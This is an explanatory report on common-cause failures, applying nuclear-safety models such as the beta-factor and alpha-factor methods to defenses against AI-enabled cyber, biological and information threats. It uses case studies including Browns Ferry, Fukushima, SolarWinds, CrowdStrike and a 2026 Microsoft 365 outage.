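# Common-cause failures across defenses against AI-enabled cyber, biological and information threats

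## What does it mean for defenses to fail from a common cause?

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components at about the same time from one shared cause. Nuclear engineers have studied such failures since the 1970s, because safety systems built to back each other up sometimes broke down together. The idea also applies to defenses against cyberattacks, biological attacks and large-scale deception, all of which artificial intelligence (AI) can make easier. Different companies and agencies run these defenses, but many of the defenses rely on the same suppliers, power grids and specialists, so one event can weaken several at once.

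### Two nuclear accidents

The standard example of a common-cause failure is a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant near Decatur, Alabama, on March 22, 1975. Workers had broken open a seal in the wall between the plant's cable room and the Unit 1 reactor building to run more cables through. While closing the hole, they held a candle to the temporary seal to check for air leaks, and the seal caught fire. Air pressure was slightly higher on the workers' side, so a draft pulled the flames through the wall. According to *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued twelve days later, the workers fought the fire on their own side, where it reached only a few feet. They did not realize it was also burning on the other side until it had damaged cables that controlled Units 1 and 2.

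The fire burned for about seven and a half hours and disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's, according to NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the fire damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them related to safety. The plant had two sets of safety equipment, called trains, so that one could take over if the other failed, but the fire damaged cables belonging to both. Lights on the control panels gave false indications. The operators lowered the pressure in the Unit 1 reactor until a condensate booster pump, which was not part of the emergency system, could push water in. Then the relief valves that kept the pressure down failed closed, and the pump could no longer supply water. According to an NRC reconstruction, the small pumps of the control rod drive system were the last source of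 water until workers repaired the valves. Normal shutdown cooling began at 9:10 the next morning.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, on March 11, 2011, a flood disabled several safety systems at once, as a fire had done in Alabama. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) gives the chronology. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, as designed. About 41 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami arrived and flooded generators, batteries and the panels that distribute power. Units 1 to 5 lost alternating current within five minutes. The plant's designers had counted on batteries for up to eight hours while workers restored a power supply. Restoring it took nine days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, and three reactor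 cores overheated in the meantime.

One generator at Unit 6 kept running. It was air-cooled and stood above the flood, and by the next morning workers had also connected it to Unit 5.

### Root causes and coupling factors

Engineers analyze events like these in terms of a root cause and a coupling factor. In the NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a 2007 manual for classifying equipment failures at American reactors, the root cause is the most basic reason that a component fails, and correcting it could prevent a repeat. The coupling factor is what several components share that lets one root cause reach them all. At Browns Ferry the root cause was the fire or, one step further back, the practice of testing for leaks with an open flame beside combustible foam. The coupling factor was location, since cables for both trains ran close enough together to burn in the same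 fire. Engineers took time to distinguish the two ideas. A year after the fire, Rubel (1976), in *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, listed both the flame test and the poor separation of cables as "dependency couplings".

Location is the easiest coupling factor to see. The NRC manual also has classes for hardware quality, design, maintenance and operation, and some of the cases are obscure. At one plant, two feedwater pumps lost suction because both drew from the top of a supply pipe, where air had collected. A third pump drew from the side of the same pipe and worked normally. A list of the plant's equipment would not have shown which two pumps would fail together.

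Root causes and coupling factors need different remedies. Removing root causes makes each component fail less often, but it does not necessarily reduce the share of failures that hit several components together. Removing the coupling factor makes the components less likely to fail together, though each is as likely to fail as before. American regulators eventually did both. The 1975 bulletin told plants to control combustible materials and sources of ignition, and a later rule required 20 feet between redundant cables. Engineers had known in principle that backup circuits should be independent. The chronology in NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* includes a regulatory guide on the subject from February 1974, thirteen months before the fire. But the plant's construction permit dated from 1966, and the review group's report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins,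 Levine and colleagues, 1976), cautioned that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been so earlier.

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. Diversity means that components differ in what they depend on and how they can fail. Browns Ferry had plenty of redundancy but lacked diversity. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, took the fire there as proof that a common cause can defeat multiple barriers. At Fukushima, the Unit 6 generator differed from the flooded ones in its cooling and its height above the sea. The NRC manual extends diversity to manufacturers, suppliers, procedures and staff, with the practical limit that plants cannot sensibly write different maintenance procedures for identical machines.

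### Common causes, cascades and coincidences

Components can also fail together in a cascading failure, in which one component's breakdown overloads or disables the next. The NRC manual gives the example of a valve on a pump's suction line that fails to open. The pump starts without proper flow and may damage itself, in which case it stays broken even after someone repairs the valve.

Two defenses can fail together by coincidence, without any link between them. If each of two pumps fails on 1 occasion in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 occasion in 10,000. A link between the failures usually makes joint failure more likely than that. If a tenth of each pump's failures came from a cause that also disabled the other (engineers call this share the beta factor), both pumps would fail on roughly 1 occasion in 1,000, about ten times as often as if the failures were independent.

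Real accidents mix common-cause failures with cascades. At Fukushima, the flood disabled several power sources, and a cascade followed when the loss of power triggered fail-safe logic that shut down the isolation condenser, which was cooling Unit 1. The loss of power also disabled the instruments, and the operators at first assumed that the condenser was still working.

Nuclear analysts use the term "common-cause failure" more narrowly than this section does. They usually exclude fires, earthquakes and losses of shared power, because a plant's fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident) already includes them. They reserve the term for shared causes that they cannot model individually or that would cost too much to model. Most of a country's defenses against AI-enabled threats have no such diagram, so the broad meaning is more suitable here. Under that meaning,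 a blackout that stops three defenses counts as a common cause if the power grid lies outside the set of defenses under study.

### What the defenses are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk with more than 100 contributing experts, defines societal resilience as a society's ability to resist shocks, absorb them, recover from them and adapt afterwards. Its examples for biological threats include systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA and flag dangerous genetic sequences before anyone produces them. Against cyberattacks, defenders use software that classifies malicious code (malware) and divide networks into segments so that an infection in one part does not reach the rest. Against deception, detection algorithms identify and label AI-generated images, video and text while a platform keeps running.

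Current efforts have been described as "uneven and largely untested". Incident response plans for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while detectors of AI-generated content are at an early stage. Most examples of these defenses come from threats that did not involve AI, and there is little concrete evidence about how well any of them work against threats that do. Funding is also short. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants of up to £4 million in total for safeguarding societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. AI can strengthen many of the defenses, for instance by spotting anomalies in network traffic or speeding up vaccine development, but the same tools may also help attackers.

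A society's defense portfolio is all the defenses it runs against different AI-enabled threats. A DNA screen, a malware detector and a deepfake detector have almost nothing in common technically, but they can share suppliers, electricity and telecommunications, AI models, data and warning sources, experts, and the political decisions and budgets that keep them going.

### Redundant layers and portfolios

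Reactor safety is a poor analogy in one respect. Two pumps back each other up, so if one fails, the other still cools the core, and disaster comes only if both stop. A malware detector and a DNA-order screen protect against different threats, so the failure of either one does harm by itself. If the screen misses a dangerous order, even a perfect malware detector won't stop it.

Suppose that a country faces one serious cyberattack and one serious biological threat each year, that each defense misses its threat 1 time in 100, and that each miss costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year from each threat, or $200 million in total. A shared cause of failure would make bad years twice as bad but about half as common. If the harms simply add, the expected loss is therefore the same whether the two defenses fail independently or always fail together, because expected losses add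 regardless of correlation.

The result changes if simultaneous harms are worse than their sum. Write S for the extra harm when both defenses fail at once. The expected loss is then

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₁₂S

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each defense fails, L₁ and L₂ the harms, and p₁₂ the chance that both fail. Correlation leaves the first two terms alone and raises p₁₂. The table uses the same numbers as before, adds a case with S at $30 billion, and adds another in which a single threat must get past both defenses to do its $10 billion of harm.

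| Expected loss per year | Defenses fail independently | Defenses always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Two threats, harms add | $200 million | $200 million |
| Two threats, $30 billion extra if both get through | $203 million | $500 million |
| One threat, two defenses in its way | $1 million | $100 million |

The bottom row is the case of the two pumps, where a shared cause multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. Most of the argument about defense portfolios concerns the middle row, where the effect of correlation depends on S. S can be large. Ransomware that shuts down hospital computers does more damage during an epidemic, and an epidemic is harder to stop if forged messages are turning people away from treatment. S can also be negative, because ransomware cannot shut down a hospital that a blackout has already closed. In that case correlation lowers the expected loss.

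One reason to expect a positive S is that recovery from different harms often draws on the same resources. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Each system's recovery time depended on what else was broken. This transport example gives no figure for a cyberattack and an outbreak in the same month, but the mechanism applies wherever two emergencies need the same people or equipment.

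Whether defenses form a portfolio or layers also depends on the threat. The DNA screen, early outbreak detection networks and vaccine stockpiles are successive layers against a pathogen, and anything that weakens all of them at once has the effect shown in the bottom row. An attacker could turn a portfolio into layers. Someone who broke into a DNA company's computers to get an order past the screen would first have to evade the malware detector, so both defenses would protect against the same threat.

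Even where harms simply add, a government might reasonably object to having all its failures in the same year. Expected loss is an average, and a state that can borrow, insure or call on its neighbors after one disaster may be unable to do so after three. In the formula, this means that S is positive.

A shared cause can also undermine a single defense, if the event that disables the defense also brings on the threat. Rubel describes three emergency generators that could not take up their load because extreme cold had made their speed governors sluggish. Rubel rated the added risk as appreciable, since a plant is also relatively likely to lose outside power and need its generators in extreme cold. At Fukushima, the earthquake that cut the grid connection also caused the tsunami that flooded the backups. An epidemic could similarly sicken the laboratory staff who track it. Routine tests measure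 the chance of failure on an ordinary day, so in such cases they underestimate the chance of failure when the defense is needed.

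## How do engineers estimate the chance that safeguards fail together?

The expected-loss formula includes p₁₂, the chance that two defenses fail together. If the failures are independent, p₁₂ is p₁ times p₂. Otherwise, someone has to estimate how much the failures overlap. Reactor engineers have worked on this problem for about fifty years, and their oldest method uses only one number besides the failure rate.

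### The beta-factor model

Start with a single component. Its probability of failure on demand, written Q, is the chance that it does not work when someone needs it. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of its failures comes from causes that also disable every other component in its group. The rest comes from faults of its own:

Q = βQ + (1 − β)Q

Now take a group of m identical components, any one of which can do the job. All of them can fail on the same occasion in two ways. Either the shared cause strikes, with probability βQ, or every component happens to fail from a fault of its own. Those separate faults are independent by assumption, so their probabilities multiply. When both routes are unlikely, the chance that everything fails is close to their sum:

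P(all m fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^m

If β is 0, the formula gives Q^m, the ordinary result for independent failures. If β is 1, it gives Q, and the whole group is no safer than one component. In between, the first term, βQ, usually dominates because increasing m shrinks only the second term. Adding more copies therefore cannot bring the group's failure probability below βQ. β is also roughly the chance that, when an operator finds one component broken, the same cause has disabled the others.

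The β-factor model dates from 1974, according to *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. Its developers wanted an easier way to calculate common-cause failures in the nuclear industry, and they took β from operating records. The review counts 20 models in the family, most of them adapted to a particular industry or project.

The model assumes that a shared cause disables either every component in a group or none of them. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* counts 341 common-cause events at American reactors from 1989 through 2021, of which only 74 disabled the whole group. In the other 267, some components kept working, or analysts gave less than full weight to part of the event. As a result, the model works well for pairs, but Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that for larger groups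 it predicts lower reliability than operators observe.

The model also treats the components as interchangeable. If three pumps share a maintenance procedure but only two share a room, a single β cannot represent both links. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) handles such cases by putting a component in several groups, each with its own β.

### Three defenses

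Suppose a malicious email must get past a mail filter, a malware detector and a network monitor before it harms a hospital. Each defense misses 5% of such attacks, so Q = 0.05, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, so β = 0.1. The shared part of Q is 0.005 and the independent part is 0.045. All three defenses then fail with probability 0.005 + 0.045³, or about 0.51%. If their failures were independent, the probability would be 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Shared causes therefore make total failure about 41 times as likely.

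| Defenses that fail | Independent failures | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| One | 13.5% | 12.3% |
| Two | 0.71% | 0.58% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 0.51% |

The average number of failures per attack is almost the same in both columns. It is 0.15 in the first and 0.149 in the second, where a shared and a separate fault occasionally hit the same defense. The chance of at least one failure falls slightly, from 14.3% to 13.3%, because some failures that would have happened in different attacks now happen in the same one. A hospital that tracked only how often at least one defense failed would therefore see a small improvement.

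Adding a fourth defense to the same group lowers the chance of total failure from 0.51% to 0.50%. A fourth defense that also misses 5% of attacks but shares no causes of failure with the others would lower it to about 0.025%. Halving β to 0.05 gives 0.26%, and halving Q gives 0.25%. So the hospital could reduce the shared weakness or improve overall quality with about the same result, provided that the better quality reduces shared faults as well as separate ones.

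### When only part of the group fails

To allow partial failures, analysts give each combination of components its own probability. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, set this out for three similar components, A, B and C. Q₁ is the chance that a given component fails alone, Q₂ the chance that a shared cause disables a given pair, and Q₃ the chance that one disables all three. Component A belongs to two pairs, AB and AC, so its total failure probability is

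Q = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃

The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses in its own plant models, obtains these values by counting events. If n_k is the number of events in which exactly k components failed, then α_k is n_k divided by the number of all failure events. The alphas for a group add up to 1. Where a plant tests the whole group at the same time, they convert to probabilities through

Q_k = k · α_k · Q / (C(m − 1, k − 1) · α_t)

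where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose a component's k − 1 companions, and α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m.

The generic reactor data for groups of three give α₁ = 0.981, α₂ = 0.0144 and α₃ = 0.0047. With these ratios and the hospital's Q of 0.05, Q₂ and Q₃ are both about 0.0007, and all three defenses fail together about 0.09% of the time. Most of that is Q₃, and the rest comes from three separate faults or from a shared failure of two defenses plus a separate fault in the third. The same ratios imply a β of 0.042. The beta-factor formula would then give 0.22%, more than twice as much, because it counts every shared failure of two defenses as a failure of all three.

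The Multiple Greek Letter model, from 1983, splits the same probability using successive fractions. β is the share of a component's failures that reach at least one other component, γ is the share of those that reach at least two others, δ is the share of those that reach at least three, and so on. In the example, β is 0.042 and γ is about 0.33, so Q₃ = βγQ is again about 0.0007. The two models contain the same information, but alphas are easier to estimate because an analyst can calculate them directly from the counts in event reports.

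Shock models start from the causes instead. In the version named after the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin, every possible subset of components has its own type of shock, which disables exactly that subset. Three components need seven rates and ten need 1,023, so nobody can estimate them all without simplifying. The binomial failure rate model uses one kind of shock that reaches the whole group, and each component then has the same independent chance of failing. Suppose that a blackout coincides with 1 attack in 50, and that each of the hospital's three defenses has an even chance of continuing to work on backup power. During a blackout, all three fail 1 time in 8 and exactly two fail 3 times in 8. Blackouts alone therefore cause total failure in 0.25% of attacks. This model suits shared dependencies that some users have prepared for and others haven't.

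### Counting failures at reactors

Reactor operators report equipment failures to an industry database and to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports and decide which failures count as common-cause failures. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives the criteria. At least two components in the same system at the same plant must have failed or degraded, close enough in time that the system might not have done its job. They must share a single cause, and that cause must not be a failure of equipment outside the components' own boundary. Two pumps that stop because their common power supply failed therefore do not count.

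Many reports are ambiguous. For example, one diesel generator may fail while an inspection finds the same wear, less advanced, in its twin. Analysts can record such a case as an impact vector, which assigns a weight to each possible outcome, perhaps 0.9 to one failure and 0.1 to two. They also have to adjust for group size, because a cause that disabled both pumps at one plant might have disabled two, three or four at a plant with four pumps. The factor they use for this adjustment was 0.85 until a 2003 update, which found that value very conservative and recommended 0.50.

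Few components have failed often enough for an estimate of their own, so analysts pool data for the same type of component across systems and plants. They then use a Bayesian update, which starts from a general estimate (the prior) and moves it toward the component's own record as evidence accumulates. For pairs of components, the prior for α₂ is 0.0205, which corresponds to a β of about 2% if a plant tests its components one at a time and about 4% if it tests them together. The previous prior, based on 1991–2005 data, was twice as high.

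The estimates can depend heavily on which plants are in the pool. Some reactors have emergency feedwater pumps driven by steam turbines, and the first version of the 2020 update gave a pair of these an α₂ of 0.0057 for failures to start. The analysts then noticed that they had counted failures at plants with only one such pump, where a joint failure is impossible. Only five American reactors had two or more, and those five had no recorded failures to start in the period, separate or shared. The revised estimate was therefore just the prior, 0.0205, more than three times the first.

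The chance of a shared failure also depends on the type of component and the cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate priors for each. The priors for pumps and generators are about 40–70% below the generic prior, while those for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, are two to three times the generic one. Priors for environmental causes, such as fire, debris or extreme temperature, are also two to three times the generic values, and priors for faults inside a component, such as wear, are about half. The equipment priors will replace the generic ones in the next update, which Idaho planned for 2026 with data through 2025. The cause priors have a weaker basis, because each pools dissimilar equipment and the database's categories often do not match the faults that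 inspectors are assessing.

The data are also becoming scarce. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about 3. Complete failures of a group fell from 25 to 2. The decline is good news about reactors, but Ma and colleagues warn that it will make estimation steadily harder and may require a new method.

### Scoring a system that has no record

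Most industries never had a database like this. Many use the checklist in IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for electronic safety systems. An assessor answers 37 questions about eight kinds of precaution, including physical separation, diversity, training and environmental testing (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024, *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*). For example, the questions cover whether signal cables for redundant channels run separately along their whole length and whether the channels use different electrical technologies. The answers earn points, and a higher score gives a lower β. For a system with two channels where either is enough on its own, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

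The checklist derives from a 1987 method by Humphreys, in which an assessor grades a system on eight attributes, adds up the corresponding weights and divides by a constant. Shorthill and colleagues reproduce the weights, which give a β of 0.3 for the worst grade on every attribute and 0.001 for the best. Humphreys chose these limits to match the range of dependent failures in the literature, so the method cannot show that a new kind of system falls outside that range.

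Redundant controllers that run the same program contain the same bugs, and inputs that trigger a bug in one are likely to trigger it in the others. Shorthill and colleagues therefore raised the upper limit for β to 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity. For defenses that consist mostly of software, their range is a more realistic starting point than the IEC's.

Any scoring rule can also mislead. In an older method, an assessor gives each of 19 precautions a value between 0 and 1, with lower values for stronger precautions, and multiplies them to get β. If 18 precautions are nearly worthless, at 0.99 each, and one is good, at 0.1, β is 0.083, which looks respectable. Govardhan Rao and colleagues object that the IEC standard does not explain how the points for each question were chosen, so nobody can add questions consistently. Their own version adds 33 questions and caps β according to safety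 culture, at 10% where it is strong, 20% where it is moderate and 30% where it is poor, but these caps are also judgments.

### Correlation and the effective number

Components in a reactor group are alike, so one Q does for all of them. Defenses against different threats will usually have different failure probabilities. For two defenses, the joint probability is

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

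where ρ is the correlation between their failures: 0 if they are independent, and positive if they tend to fail together. When both probabilities are small and equal, ρ is close to β. In the earlier example of a country with two defenses that each fail 1 time in 100, a correlation of 0.1 raises p₁₂ from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. If simultaneous failure causes an extra $30 billion of harm, the expected loss rises from $203 million to about $233 million a year.

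Correlations can be misleading when defenses fail at very different rates. If one defense fails 1% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, their correlation ρ is only about 0.2 even if the second fails every time the first does. A reader used to correlations on a scale up to 1 would mistake that for weak dependence.

Another common summary is the effective number. Suppose that n detectors each give a noisy score for the same video, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average score is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single score. With independent detectors it would be 1/n times. Equating the two gives the number of independent detectors that would be equally informative:

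n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten detectors with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent detectors. A hundred would count as 1.98, and adding more would never bring the total to 2, because the limit is 1/ρ.

This formula is about averaging, and it can overstate the protection from a set of defenses when the main danger is that they all fail at once. The hospital's three defenses have a correlation of about 0.095, which gives an effective number of 2.5. But all three fail together 0.51% of the time, as often as about 1.8 independent defenses with the same Q would. The figure of 1.8 is the right one when an attacker must get past all three defenses to reach a network, while 2.5 applies to averaging three opinions about one email.

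### Do these estimates transfer to society-wide defenses?

The nuclear evidence comes from many similar parts in a few kinds of plant. A country has perhaps a handful of defenses against each AI-enabled threat, and they have little in common technically. If each defense in a group fails on 5% of demands (Q = 0.05) and a tenth of those failures are shared (β = 0.1), a shared failure occurs about once in 200 demands. With one serious test a year, the first would take 200 years on average, and the country would need several to estimate β with any confidence. Analysts can avoid this problem for defenses that can be tested thousands of times in a laboratory, such as AI auditors that check other models' work, but not for a national outbreak response.

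The NRC's reactor data describe redundant parts within one system, and its models leave out failures that cross from one system to another, so borrowing its figures does not solve the problem. NRC staff say the omission can understate risk. They also advise against grouping equipment that differs enough to need its own failure data, although shared factors such as maintenance practices may still make it fail together. In 1998, shaft packing failed in both the motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps at one plant. The drives were deliberately different, but the pumps had the same kind of packing. A malware detector and a DNA-order screen could similarly share a software library.

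There is some evidence that coupling weakens with distance. When NRC staff looked for common-cause events that struck neighboring reactors at the same site at about the same time, they found 10 among the 341. They now recommend multiplying the usual parameters by 0.1 for such cases until better estimates exist. That multiplier may not suit separate national defenses, even though they are at least as far apart as two reactors, because distance does not rule out a shared source of failure. Six of the ten events involved strainers, which tend to clog together when fish, debris or ice arrive in the water that both reactors draw on. The staff expect coupling between reactors to be weaker than within one reactor in most cases, but they allow that it could be as strong for certain environmental events like these. They also note that their search would have missed cases in which a shared cause produced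 only one failure at each reactor.

A more basic objection is that a reactor β excludes the links that matter most here. Nuclear analysts model fires, floods and losses of shared power separately, so β covers only the remaining causes, such as common design or poor maintenance. The obvious links between defenses against cyberattacks, epidemics and deception are electricity, cloud providers and specialist staff. A β for a whole portfolio that included these links could be higher than the reactor values, even if the defenses are less alike.

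In work on digital control systems, Ma and colleagues distinguish a bug that disables redundant copies of one control system from a control system failure that disables several pieces of equipment downstream. They suggest modeling the downstream links explicitly. An analyst applying this to a defense portfolio would give a shared power supplier or AI model its own probability of failure, and keep β for links that nobody has identified. This takes more work than choosing a single number, but it shows which supplier the risk comes from.

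These estimates can also go out of date. The reactor prior halved between two overlapping periods of about fifteen and nineteen years, even though the industry replaces equipment slowly. A malware detector may change its model several times a year, so a β estimated from last year's failures may describe defenses no longer in use. An attacker who looks for a shared weakness can also make joint failure much more likely than past data would suggest.

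β can also move the wrong way when defenses improve. Suppose that the hospital's engineers remove two-thirds of the faults that are particular to each defense and none of the shared ones. The independent part of Q falls from 0.045 to 0.015 and the shared part stays at 0.005, so Q drops from 0.05 to 0.02. β rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The three defenses are each much better, and the chance that all fail has fallen slightly, from 0.51% to 0.50%, yet a league table of betas would rank the hospital lower than before. The product βQ, the rate of shared failures itself, does not have this defect and is the better figure to track.

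Checking the other defenses after one has failed doesn't help much either. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* describes plant owners who spent considerable resources trying to show that a failure was independent, by testing the redundant equipment or comparing small parts such as springs and switches. Often the real deficiency was in the organization, such as in its maintenance program, and could have affected the other equipment later. Under the NRC's rule, a successful test of the second component does not remove the potential for common-cause failure. Similarly, if a deepfake detector fails during an election while the malware detector keeps working, that is little evidence that both would survive the loss of a shared supplier.

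Neither the reactor tables nor the IEC checklist includes a β for a group of cyber, biological and information defenses, so any value taken from them would be a guess, though a range of guesses can still be useful. With three defenses and Q at 0.05, all three would fail together about 5 times as often as independent defenses if β were 0.01, and about 120 times as often if β were 0.3. The lower β is similar to that of a good pair of pumps, and the higher one is the maximum that Humphreys' method allows for hardware.

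## How does a fault at one supplier reach many sectors?

Outside the nuclear industry, a supplier's fault is among the best-documented reasons that defenses fail together. In four cases since 2020, intruders hid a backdoor in a company's software update, a security firm sent its customers a faulty file, a bug jammed the servers in front of Microsoft's email service, and researchers found two critical flaws in a programming language that most websites use.

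### SolarWinds: a trusted update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their own networks. Intruders got into the system on which SolarWinds built Orion and added a source file containing a backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the software as genuine, so it passed customers' routine checks. About 18,000 customers installed the infected updates, which the company released between March and June 2020. The intruders broke further into the networks of fewer than 1% of them. In February 2021 the White House said nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised, and the US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

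Orion's customers shared a supplier and the habit of installing updates promptly, as security experts advise. In this case, a customer who had not updated Orion for months was safer than one who had kept it up to date. Orion also kept working, so any test of whether it could monitor a network would have succeeded throughout.

Nobody raised the alarm until December 2020, when the security company FireEye traced a breach of its own network to the update. The nine agencies included the Department of Homeland Security, which houses the agency that protects civilian federal networks. The Associated Press later reported that the intruders had got into the email accounts of some of the department's cybersecurity staff. On December 13 that agency ordered civilian departments to disconnect Orion, so they lost a monitoring tool just when they needed to search their networks. The search took months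 because the intruders had often set up other ways in that fixing Orion could not close.

### CrowdStrike: a faulty update to a defense

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs in the core of the Windows operating system and watches for attacks. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out new detection rules that used 21 input fields, while the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing field, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. Apple and Linux computers running Falcon kept working.

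CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed did so again whenever they restarted and could not download the correction. Technicians had to start many of them in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to type in a long recovery key, and some administrators found that they had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again by July 25, six days after the update.

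The damage was out of proportion to the number of machines affected because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organizations, which then included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

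### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a subscription bundle of email, chat, file storage and security tools. Most users of Exchange Online, its email service, could not open their mailboxes from 16:20 UTC on November 12, 2026, to 16:10 UTC the next day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (November 20, 2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that was present only in a configuration used for Exchange Online.

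Connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft services pass through gateway servers. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that in July Microsoft installed a Windows fix made just for these servers. Under heavy load, the fix could cause lock contention, in which many processes wait for the same locked resource until the server stops responding. Microsoft had introduced the change in stages over several weeks, and for more than three months nothing went wrong. Information Age, which obtained the company's preliminary report, says in *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) that Microsoft had run its load tests only on older, weaker machines. Newer servers with more processor cores were more prone to the fault.

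Three conditions together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft considered even this combination within normal operating limits. The preliminary report, dated November 15, had put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and blamed it on an unrelated issue the day before. Identifying maintenance as the cause matters because a company can schedule maintenance, unlike a breakdown, for a quieter week.

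The Teams traffic had moved because of a safety feature. Microsoft runs two independent gateway systems with different designs, and Teams, its chat and meeting service, can switch between them when one has trouble. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams switched automatically to the gateway that Exchange uses. Isolated servers then began to fail in some regions. The switch protected Teams from a problem on one gateway, but it also made Teams and Exchange depend on the same gateway.

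As servers jammed, the traffic controls sent their users to healthy servers. If total traffic stays the same and spreads evenly, losing 14% of servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, and losing 80% raises it to five times the usual level. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding. Microsoft had divided the gateways into regional units to keep a failure from spreading, but a separate fault defeated the barriers between them.

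This was both a common-cause failure and a cascade, as at Fukushima. All the servers had received the July fix, so they shared the same weakness. The redirected traffic then created the heavy load that exposed it, apparently even in regions where it was night and demand was low. Regional separation alone would have given little protection if the load had peaked everywhere at once.

Recovery was slow because restarted servers jammed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them, and because Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not work on one that was months old. Engineers took about three hours to establish that overall traffic had not risen and that the load came from servers dropping out. At 07:20 UTC on November 13, 15 hours into the outage, they began restoring the earlier code, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12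 November 2026*, Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on November 14, after clearing a backlog of delayed email. Microsoft lost no incoming mail.

### Which defenses the outage weakened

The services on Microsoft's list include Exchange Online, Teams, Defender, Intune and Purview. Defender detects malware and suspicious activity, Intune lets administrators manage employees' devices, and Purview controls how an organization handles its data. One fault in the email gateway therefore affected the tools that organizations use to communicate about an attack and some of those they use to detect and contain it.

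Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could move off the failing gateway, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). Exchange Online was too large to move. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, but features that depend on mailbox data failed, so the second gateway protected Teams only partly.

The extent of the damage to the security tools is less clear. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists Defender and Intune among the services that went down, while *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reports only technical issues with Intune. Neither account shows that Defender stopped blocking malware on individual computers. A detector can also keep working while its warnings fail to reach anyone, and *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) raises this concern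 about critical security alerts. According to an iTnews headline, phishers, who send forged messages to steal passwords, were quick to exploit the outage.

Public services in many countries had trouble. Deutscher reported effects on hospitals, schools, public transport and several US municipalities, and delays to some court cases. In Britain, the National Pharmacy Association warned that pharmacies might process prescriptions more slowly. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also lists police departments and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected.

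The most direct physical harm came at a theme park hotel in Germany. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reported that the outage blocked chlorine alerts and that 15 guests were injured. The outage did not release the chlorine, but it removed the warning during the same 24 hours that the hotel needed it.

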